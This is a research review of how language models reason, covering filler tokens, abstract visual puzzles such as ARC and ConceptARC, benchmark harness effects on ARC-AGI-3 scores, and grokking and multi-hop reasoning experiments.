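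The effect also depends on the filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested a large Qwen3 model on multiplying four-digit numbers. In one set-up, the model answered correctly 90.6 per cent of the time. Fibonacci numbers as filler raised its accuracy by 1.5 per cent, but names of animals, fruits or colours reduced it to almost zero. On another task, every filler helped, but never as much as a real chain of thought.

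A dot gives the model another position at which it can use all its layers, and later tokens can use the results through attention. But the dot carries no result back to the first layer, so the number of layers still limits the longest chain of dependent steps. The gains from dots therefore show what extra parallel computation can do. A real chain of thought also adds serial steps, and it leaves a record in words that the model can check.

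### Deduction or redescription?

Some written steps affect the answer much more than others. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for the sentences that most influenced the rest of the reasoning. One way is to have the model replace a sentence and finish the solution many times, then see how often the final answer changes. The most influential sentences were typically ones where the model made a plan or went back on an earlier step.

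Both kinds direct a search, which fits Newell and Simon's view of problem solving better than it fits a simple division between concepts and deductions. Neither is a simple deduction, and neither necessarily changes the representation. A plan to colour the squares in the chessboard problem introduces a new category, but "Now I'll add the three totals" only announces the next calculation.

Sometimes the written steps have little effect on the answer. According to *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning doesn't in general make the answer depend more on the chain of thought. The models could solve many of the test tasks without one, and in some cases the answer was effectively determined before they began to write.

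Yue and colleagues print two of the base model's solutions to AIME problems, and their decisive steps are quite different. In one problem, the model has to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two numbers read across add up to 999 and the three numbers read down add up to 99. Without these conditions, there are a million ways to fill the grid. The model works out that the two digits in each column must add up to 9, so the top row determines the bottom one. It then finds that the digits in the top row must add up to 8, recognises a standard counting problem and answers 45. This redescription removes nearly all of the search, as colouring the squares does for the cut chessboard, but the model needs some algebra to reach it.

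In the other problem, 900 residents each own some of four things, and the question is how many own all four. The model writes down a correct equation at once, but adds the numbers wrongly and gets a negative number of residents. It rejects this as impossible and tries to count the people who own exactly one thing, but reaches another contradiction. It then returns to its original equation and finds the right answer, 73, although it still makes two addition mistakes, getting 1,924 instead of 2,024 and 805 instead of 905, which cancel out. The model had a suitable representation from the start, and writing mainly gave it more chances to get the arithmetic right.

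Two hand-picked solutions can't show which kind of step is more common, but *OMEGA* (2025) gives some evidence about which is easier to train. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on one familiar type of geometry problem by nearly 70 percentage points, from 13 per cent. On problems that required a new solution strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings, and in one case training made the base model worse. This kind of training seems better at making known steps reliable than at finding a new approach. But a new strategy can also be an unfamiliar sequence of deductions, so these failures don't all come from a missing concept.

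## When a model fails an abstract puzzle, does it misperceive or misreason?

When a model fails a hard maths problem, it is often unclear whether it lacked a concept or made a bad inference. Abstract visual puzzles make the two easier to tell apart, because they require little knowledge and a researcher can compare the model's description of the picture with the picture itself. The best-known collection is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

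In one puzzle, a five-by-five grid has a green shape in the upper left and a two-by-two block in the lower right. Three cells of the block are blue and one is yellow. The rule is to rotate the green shape by an amount that depends on the yellow cell's position. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also presents the puzzle as rows of numbers, with one digit for each colour. This version begins with the rows 0 0 3 0 0 and 3 3 3 0 0 and ends with 0 0 0 4 1 and 0 0 0 1 1. It takes some work to notice that the 3s form a single shape, because vertically adjacent cells are now five digits apart. In ARC's largest grids, they are 30 digits apart.

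Chollet wanted ARC to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, rather than accumulated knowledge. The puzzles therefore assume only ideas that he considered close to innate in people, such as objects, numbers and simple geometry. He argued that this allows fair comparisons between people and machines. Wang and colleagues object that the comparison isn't fair if ARC mostly rewards human eyesight. They don't report testing people on the number version, but their example makes the objection plausible.

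### Describing each picture first

Wang and colleagues tested vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text. In the usual one-stage test, the model receives all of a puzzle's pictures together and tries to solve it. In their two-stage version, the model first describes each picture without seeing the others, so it can't yet look for a rule that connects them. It then receives all the pictures again, each with its description, and tries to solve the puzzle.

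They used three sets of puzzles:

- Mini-ARC has smaller grids and simpler transformations than ARC.
- Bongard-LOGO shows two groups of drawings. One group shares a concept that the other lacks, and the model has to decide which group a new drawing belongs to.
- ACRE shows six examples of objects and a board that may or may not light up. For new combinations of objects, the model has to say whether the board will light up, stay dark or do something the examples don't settle.

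| Puzzles and model | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
| Bongard-LOGO, GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |

GPT-4o is an OpenAI model from 2024, and LLaVA-1.5 is a much weaker open model. When GPT-4o wrote the ACRE descriptions and LLaVA did the rest, success rose to 82.5 per cent, closing most of the gap between LLaVA and the 93 per cent that GPT-4o reached alone in one stage.

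The researchers then read the models' reasoning on samples of 50 or 100 puzzles and assigned each failure to the first step that went wrong.

| Puzzles and set-up | Failures | Misperceived an example | Inferred a wrong rule | Misperceived the new picture | Misapplied the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, GPT-4o, one stage | 44 of 50 | 38 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Mini-ARC, GPT-4o, two stages | 37 of 50 | 22 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
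| Bongard-LOGO, GPT-4o, one stage | 38 of 100 | 25 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Bongard-LOGO, GPT-4o, two stages | 27 of 100 | 10 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| ACRE, LLaVA, one stage | 38 of 50 | 29 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| ACRE, LLaVA, two stages | 32 of 50 | 22 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| ACRE, GPT-4o describes, LLaVA solves | 9 of 50 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues attribute about 80 per cent of failures to perception. Across the three one-stage samples, perception accounts for 103 of 120 failures (86 per cent).

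### What the error counts hide

Assigning each failure to the earliest faulty step makes reasoning look better than it is. A model that misreads the first example might not have found the rule anyway, but the failure still counts as a perception error. In the one-stage Mini-ARC sample, 11 of the 50 puzzles had no recorded perception error, and GPT-4o failed five of them. With descriptions, 26 puzzles had no recorded perception error, and it failed 13 of them. If GPT-4o still failed half the puzzles it perceived correctly, perfect perception would raise its score to only about 50 per cent. That estimate could be too high, because the puzzles it still misperceived may be harder.

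The descriptions also sort what is in a picture into useful categories. The prompts told the describing model to attend to what people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes, and the puzzles' rules use the same features. In the rotation puzzle, a list of 25 cell colours would be accurate but not much help, while "A green shape, and a small block with one yellow corner" gives the solver the two categories it needs. Hofstadter and his co-authors complained in 1992 that programmers did this work for their programs. Here a model wrote the descriptions, but people told it what kind of thing to look for. Much of what Wang and colleagues call perception is therefore concept formation at run time, and their gains are better evidence that good categories matter than that seeing the picture accurately does.

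The ACRE result may depend on something similar. To work out which object lights the board, a solver has to recognise the same object in several pictures. If GPT-4o described an object in the same words every time, LLaVA could match it by the wording alone. LLaVA's own scores are also hard to interpret. If each question was scored separately, guessing among three answers would get about a third right, so 22 and 34.5 per cent wouldn't show that LLaVA could solve these puzzles at all.

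Wang and colleagues credit better perception for the whole gain from using the same model's descriptions, since the descriptions don't make the rule easier to infer. But the two-stage version also gives the model more text before it answers, and extra tokens can help by themselves. A control in which the model wrote equally long but uninformative text would have separated the two effects.

### The right answer by another rule

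Another way to rule out misread pictures is to give a model the puzzle as digits instead. Beger, Yi and colleagues (*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, 2025) did this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 fairly simple puzzles about 16 concepts, such as inside and outside. They tested three models that reason in writing before they answer: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. With digits and a medium amount of reasoning, o3 completed 77.1 per cent of the grids correctly, Gemini 66.0 and Claude 60.2. None reached 6 per cent when given pictures. People, who saw only pictures, got 73 per cent right.

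GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, solved only 14.6 per cent of the puzzles when they were presented as digits. o3 scored more than 60 percentage points higher with the same digits, so errors in reading images can't explain the gap. But both models still had to group the digits into objects, so o3 could have done better because it formed better categories, reasoned for longer, or both.

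The researchers also asked the models to state the rule in words and compared it with the one the puzzle's designers intended. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by the arbitrary number representing their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fits all the examples but gives the wrong answer for the new grid. Beger and colleagues call such a rule correct but unintended.

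The table shows the results for o3. The middle column combines the researchers' figures for correct and incorrect grids, and the last column covers unintended rules and rules that don't fit the examples.

| Input and setting | Correct grid | Intended rule, all puzzles | Another rule, among correct grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, low effort | 68% | 54% | 28% |
| Digits, medium effort | 77% | 55% | 32% |
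| Digits, low effort, Python | 68% | 48% | 33% |
| Digits, medium effort, Python | 76% | 57% | 27% |
| Pictures, low effort | 7% | 32% | 19% |
| Pictures, medium effort | 6% | 30% | 44% |
| Pictures, low effort, Python | 18% | 38% | 21% |
| Pictures, medium effort, Python | 29% | 40% | 30% |

With Python and medium effort, Gemini also used another rule for about 27 per cent of the grids it got right when the puzzles were given as digits, and Claude did for about 19 per cent. People did for about 7 per cent, though the researchers couldn't classify nearly a fifth of the rules behind people's correct grids.

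More reasoning helped o3 when it was given the puzzle grids as digits, but not when it was given only pictures. Access to Python helped with pictures but not with digits, probably because o3 could use computer-vision software to recover the grid from the image. Longer reasoning seems to help only when the model has an accurate input to reason about.

When o3 saw the puzzles as pictures, at medium effort and without Python, it stated the intended rule for about 30 per cent of them but drew the correct grid for only 6 per cent. Models often got the size of the grid wrong or put an object slightly out of place. They saw the pictures well enough to grasp the rule but not to reproduce every cell, so their scores on pictures understate how often they found the rule.

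The failures with digits are evidence against a simple choice between perception and reasoning. When o3 had access to Python and medium effort but produced a wrong grid, 52 per cent of its rules fitted every example and relied on an unintended feature. In those cases it had read the digits correctly and found a real pattern, but the category it chose didn't carry over to the new grid. Wang and colleagues' scheme would have to count this as faulty inductive reasoning, but it is closer to the apprentice mechanic's failure to recognise a weak battery.

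Judging which rule a model meant takes some interpretation, but four annotators working independently agreed about 85 per cent of the time. The models also varied between runs. When they were given 48 puzzles three times each, a model's rule received the same label all three times in only about 55 per cent of cases. Nobody has tested whether people given digits would use the same shortcuts.

A smaller experiment suggests that recent models rely partly on the familiar digit format. Beger and colleagues replaced each digit with a symbol such as ! or ?, leaving the puzzles and their rules unchanged. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from about 79 to 65 per cent on the original ARC puzzles, and from about 23 to 15 per cent on a harder set. The researchers suspect that the model had trained on ARC puzzles in the usual format, although some of the loss could come from how it splits unusual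 strings of punctuation into tokens.

### Scores in 2026

The models in these experiments are now old. The original ARC is called ARC-AGI-1, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has added two more. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder puzzles. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

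ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for a level:

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that takes 20 actions where the human reference player took 10 therefore scores 25 per cent. The score counts only actions in the game, not the computation between them. At launch, every model tested scored below 1 per cent.

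Scores now depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter.

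| Model | Reported | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results the foundation released that month. In the same results, the winning competition entry scored 91.25 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles, up from 24.03 per cent a year earlier.

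### Representation, reasoning or memory?

The clearest evidence is for better management of context. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with the official harness and then with two general settings, one that keeps earlier reasoning and one that summarises long histories. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted general settings of this kind as fair.

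Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort point the same way.

| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning effort beats Astra at maximum effort without the adapter by 34 points. But this doesn't show that reasoning was unimportant, because the setting controls how much the model thinks before a move, and a game gives it many moves to compute on. With the adapter, the run with no effort cost $23,457, more than the $17,332 at maximum effort, so the model didn't use less computation overall. In the standard column, no effort oddly scored twice as high as low effort, and ARC Prize doesn't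 explain why.

Keeping context is also hard to separate from reasoning and representation, because the model keeps the results of both. Suppose the model works out that yellow tiles open doors. If the harness deletes that conclusion, the model has to form the category "key" again on the next move and infer again what to do with a key. With the adapter, it doesn't have to repeat either step.

ARC Prize thinks Opus 5 did better because of stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder cites as evidence that Opus translated tasks into algebraic notation and wrote equations for reflections. Astra went further and invented a shorthand for each game, with entries for the positions of objects, the lengths of mechanisms and the order of planned moves. But a notation is a representation, and a good one can make the reasoning that follows much shorter, so the use of notation could reflect either better reasoning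 or better representation.

ARC Prize also found that models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. These results don't establish that finding the right description is the hard part, because a model can make few moves either by recognising at once what kind of game it is playing or by working through hundreds of possibilities before each move.

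Earlier in the year, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with a custom, human-built harness, and zero on an unfamiliar game. The Decoder concludes that perceiving the game wasn't the bottleneck. I find this convincing if perceiving means reading the screen, especially since ARC-AGI-3 can give models its frames as text. But the harness may also have supplied the categories that matter in the familiar game, so Opus may have scored zero on the other because it lacked a suitable representation of it.

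Training may have taught newer models what such games are usually like. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzles, and found a much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8 than on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder reports that in a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below Opus 4.8. Stating the rules before trying anything looks like recognition, which would mean that much of the gain comes from concepts learned during training. Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement, and Witness can't show what the model trained on.

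The smallest successful systems suggest that repeated computation can achieve a good deal with little stored knowledge. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the year's main development as the refinement loop, in which a program uses feedback to improve its solution to each puzzle step by step. Some of these systems use networks with only 7 million parameters and no earlier training on other data. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch that scored 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Refinement loops resemble Newell and Simon's search, though they may be searching for a better description of the puzzle as well as for an answer.

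None of these results isolates one cause. GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Astra differ in their training and probably in much else, and OpenAI reports one combined score for its two settings. A better test would keep the model, harness and effort fixed, and give the model a correct written account of each game's objects and mechanics. If Astra then scored close to 100 per cent with the standard harness, its failures without the account would come mostly from having to find and remember the right description. If it stayed near 63 per cent, they would come mostly from planning.

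## During training, do concepts form before the inferences that use them?

A network may learn a concept and the inferences that use it at different times during training. If the network starts to answer new questions correctly soon after it forms the right representation, the representation was probably harder to learn than the inferences. If correct answers come much later, the network also had to learn how to use the representation.

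### Adding on a clock

Power and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found that small networks learning arithmetic soon got every training example right but failed on examples they hadn't seen until they had trained for much longer. Modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, became the standard case. Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, found that a network's vectors for the numbers formed a circle once it had generalised. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer calculates with such circles.

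On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The cosine and sine of these angles are (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5). Two school formulas give the position of the sum:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The result is the point at 60 degrees, which represents 2. The same formulas work for all 144 pairs of hours, and they map 9 + 5, 10 + 4 and 1 + 1 to the same point. That point works as a concept because the last step can treat all these pairs alike.

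Training rewards only right answers. Placing numbers on a circle doesn't produce right answers unless the network can also add angles, and adding angles doesn't work if the numbers are scattered at random. The network therefore has to learn the representation and the rule together. According to Nanda and colleagues, it does this gradually while still relying on memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums jumps only later, as the network discards what it memorised, so the long delay in grokking isn't a delay between having a concept and using it.

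### Same or different

In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) trained small networks to judge whether two inputs are the same. Each input is a list of random numbers, which they call a symbol. The training pairs come from a limited set of symbols and the test pairs use new ones, so remembering the training symbols isn't enough to answer correctly on the test.

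They first showed by hand that a network with four hidden units can do the task. If s₁ is the sum of the numbers in one input and s₂ the sum in the other, the units compute

score = |s₁ + s₂| − ρ × |s₁ − s₂|

and a positive score means "same". Identical inputs make the last term zero, so the score is positive. Suppose two different inputs have sums of 3 and 2. With ρ = 1 the score is 4, which is wrong, but with ρ = 10 it is −5, which is right. Over random pairs of different inputs, this network is right half the time with ρ = 1 and about 94 per cent of the time with ρ = 10.

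Whether a network learns something like this depends on how much its internal representations change during training, which Tong and Pehlevan call richness and controlled with a single setting. When richness is low, the hidden units stay close to their random starting values. The network can still use a perceptual shortcut, because the total of all the numbers varies more when the two inputs are identical. But it needs many examples, and doubling the length of the lists may require up to four times as many training symbols. When richness was high, the hidden units came to add or subtract the two inputs, as in the handmade solution. An approximate theory predicts that such a network will get 91 per cent of new pairs right after training on three symbols and 97 per cent after five, whatever the length of the lists, and the simulations agreed closely.

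The pattern mostly held for images. Richer networks needed fewer training examples to match patterns of black and white squares, or shapes made of five squares that might be rotated. They also coped better with larger images. In a third task, the networks had to judge whether two photographs belonged to the same class, such as the same kind of object, when the classes were new to them. Richer networks generally did better again, but the richest did worst, which Tong and Pehlevan think may be due to overfitting.

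In the handmade solution, little remains to be done once the hidden units have compared the inputs, so learning sameness is mostly learning a representation. But those units compare the inputs by subtraction, which could equally count as the inference. The rich and lazy networks had the same architecture, and networks of equal size perform the same number of operations on each pair, so a better concept reduced the number of examples needed without reducing the computation per answer.

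### Learning to combine two facts

Multi-hop questions make it easier to separate concept formation from inference, because an experimenter can test for the bridge entity separately from the answer. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts, and on two-hop questions that combined only facts from a main group containing 95 per cent of them.

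The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, it never answered more than 9.2 per cent of new questions about the main group correctly. Its accuracy on them came close to 100 per cent only after about fifty times as many steps. The bridge was already prominent in layer 5 when this long period began, but its influence on the answer grew over the period. This evidence suggests that the model had the concept early and took a long time to learn the inference.

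Wang and colleagues explain the eventual change by how much each method has to store. Memorising everything requires storing 40,000 facts and 273,600 answers to two-hop questions, while looking up one fact and then another requires at most two copies of the facts, or 80,000 items. In the long run, training favours the method that stores less, partly because of a penalty on large weights. The delay also depends on the data. When the researchers raised the number of two-hop questions per main-group fact from 7.2 to 18, the model answered 96.7 per cent of new questions correctly before it had finished fitting the training data.

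However, a bridge that can be read from the model's activations may not yet be a concept. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, used almost the same set-up and could identify the bridge from the activations in 92.1 per cent of cases while the model was still memorising. They then copied these activations from one question into another. In the Dallas example, this would be like copying the activation for "the state containing Dallas" into "the capital of the state containing Miami", which should change the answer from Tallahassee to Austin. During the memorising phase, copying the activations hardly ever changed the answer as expected.

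Later, activations for the same bridge in different questions became more similar, and accuracy on new questions rose as they did. While the activations were still scattered, a readout could identify the bridge in each case, but the model couldn't yet treat those cases alike, as a concept would allow. Concept formation therefore probably accounts for part of the long delay that Wang and colleagues observed.

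The reverse also occurs. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues left out the main group's single facts and kept the two-hop questions. At first the model could name many of the bridges when asked for them directly, but it lost this ability while its accuracy on two-hop questions kept rising. A representation can therefore be readable or usable without being both, so a readout alone can't show when a concept formed.

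Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the grouping directly in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. In a question the model could answer, they replaced the activation for the bridge with one from a different fact that leads to the same bridge. Early in training, this usually changed the answer. As training went on, the answer increasingly stayed the same, first with replacements from the main group and later with those from the other 5 per cent. Accuracy on new questions that began with each kind of fact rose at about the same time.

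### A bridge that the next step can't use

Neither team's standard models learned to answer questions whose second hop used a fact from the remaining 5 per cent, although they had learned the fact itself. Suppose a model has learned the capital of Texas only as a single fact. Given the words "Texas" and "capital", its lower layers produce a representation of Austin, and its upper layers only have to turn that into a word. In a two-hop question, the lower layers produce a representation of Texas instead, so the upper layers would have to look up its capital, which they have never learned to do.

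Zhang and colleagues found support for this explanation. For single facts, a simple linear map could predict the final layer's activations almost perfectly from those in layer 5, so the upper layers added little. The prediction was clearly worse for two-hop questions. They then trained only the upper layers on the missing facts, using internal activations as input instead of words, and accuracy on the questions the model had failed rose substantially. This means the model already had a good enough concept of the bridge but lacked the next step.

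A looped model shouldn't have this problem, because it can use the same stored facts in every round. But Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, found that such a model can still fail. They invented two separate sets of 500 entities and trained the model on all the single facts about both, but only on two-hop questions about one of them. The model ran its layers twice. After the first round, it gave the correct bridge a probability of practically 100 per cent for both sets, yet it often got the answer wrong:

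| New two-hop questions | Accuracy | Accuracy after realigning the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| About the set used in two-hop training | 71.1% | close to 100% |
| About the other set | 8.3% | close to 100% |

To realign the bridge, the researchers took the word that the model rated most likely after the first round and mixed its input vector into the activation:

new activation = (1 − α) × old activation + α × input vector of the word

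With α = 0.1, accuracy on the other set rose from 8.3 to 25.9 per cent, and with α around 0.5 it came close to 100. The model was not retrained or told the bridge. Before this change, the activation pointed in a quite different direction from the word's input vector, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The layers had learned to look up facts from clean input vectors, but the bridge reached them in a different form. Making the change inside the network has roughly the same effect as writing the word down.

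This is the best evidence in these studies that representation can be the obstacle. The model already had everything it needed for the next step, and a better form of the bridge was enough to make that step work. Another interpretation is that the model hadn't learned to use the bridge in the form it produced. Zhang and colleagues repaired a similar mismatch by training the layers that receive the bridge instead. If either repair works, the failure can't be clearly attributed to the concept or to the inference.

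### Right answers by another route

Some models learn to answer new questions without using the bridge. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a looped model extra two-hop questions in which the less common facts appeared only as the second hop. Its accuracy on new questions rose late in training, as in ordinary grokking, but it didn't reach its answers through a correctly identified bridge. When the researchers later taught it new facts, it memorised them but couldn't combine them with old ones.

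Models that did use the bridge could apply new facts only in the first hop. When a new fact came first in a question, they often found the bridge and completed the second hop immediately, but when it came second, they found the bridge and then failed. The layers are shared, so the fact should have been available in both rounds. A mismatch like the one Fu and colleagues found could explain the failure, but He and colleagues didn't test for it.

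Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, added training examples in which the model had to repeat each bridge entity it was given. Even a model that only adds up its input vectors and applies one linear readout could then answer new two-hop questions. Such a model cannot perform two successive steps. Instead, training had linked the subject directly to the answer, much as it might link "Dallas" to "Austin".

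The shortcut became less reliable as the number of possible two-hop questions about each subject increased. Standard transformers declined similarly, which suggests that they used the shortcut too. Starting from smaller weights or penalising large ones more heavily helped. In one of these runs, the representation came slightly before the inference. The model's activation for the first hop became similar to its activation for the bridge before accuracy on new questions had risen, and similarity and accuracy then increased together.

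### Larger models and pretraining

Ye and colleagues also trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on their invented facts. Its activations for the same bridge became similar to one another early in training, but its accuracy on new two-hop questions rose only later. In the small model, the two had risen together. The researchers conclude that a consistent representation is necessary but not sufficient, because the model must separately learn the second hop. If larger models generally form concepts sooner, learning to use them may account for more of the delay, but this result comes from one model on one artificial task.

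Evidence from ordinary pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, is more indirect. Lin and colleagues asked saved versions of the language model OLMo 2 to repeat a given token. They take the results as a sign that models learn during pretraining to link a word they read to the same word when they write it. Their small networks had to learn this link from special exercises.

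They then trained several pretrained models further on single facts and gave them prompts that left out the middle step of a two-hop question, such as "the novel was born in the city of", which omits the author. For questions the models now answered correctly, the right city had also become more likely after the incomplete prompt. Some of the improvement therefore seems to come from a direct association between novel and city, even in models pretrained on a great deal of text.

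Neither test follows particular concepts through pretraining. To do that, researchers could use a series of saved checkpoints. At each one, they could measure how similar the model's activations for Texas are when different clues point to it, then swap those activations between questions. If the swaps began to work long before the model could name the capital from the same clues, the concept would have formed before the inference. Repeating this for many concepts, including ones that take several words to express, would show whether the order found with invented facts is typical.

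### Time spent learning is not computation used

The order of learning is weak evidence of how much computation each part takes. In He and colleagues' model, fitting the training data took about 100,000 steps. The model needed another 200,000 to identify bridges consistently in questions with the less common facts, and it used those bridges stably only after a million steps in total. Since every step takes the same amount of compute, one might assign 20 per cent of the training compute to identifying bridges and 70 per cent to using them.

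But when the researchers added two-hop questions that used the less common facts in both positions, within 300,000 training steps all the model's correct answers to new questions with those facts went through the bridge. This model transferred to new facts as well as the model trained for longer, and it reached its answers in the same way, so we can't use the difference in training time to work out how the computation divides between concepts and inference.

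Counting layers in the finished network can suggest the opposite division of computation from measuring training time. In Wang and colleagues' eight-layer model, the first hop uses the first five layers and the second has only the last three, although the second took far longer to learn.

Results from such tasks may also not carry over to large models, as Massoli and colleagues warn about their own synthetic tasks. Ye and colleagues argue that their mix of data is realistic because text seldom presents facts in isolation, but the mix matters a great deal. Their model learned to use the less common facts as a first hop when these made up 20 per cent of all facts, but not when they made up 50 or 70 per cent. The kind of inference matters too. Wang and colleagues' transformers never learned to combine two facts they had seen only on their own, but they did learn to compare entities using such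 facts.

These tasks also make concept formation unusually easy. Each invented entity has its own token, so the model doesn't have to discover which entities exist and only has to produce a consistent representation of each. An apprentice mechanic, by contrast, has to discover that clicking noises, dim headlights and slow cranking are signs of the same fault. The second hop is also simple, since it only retrieves another fact. An experiment that hid the categories and required a real deduction would be a better test of whether concepts or inferences take longer to learn.
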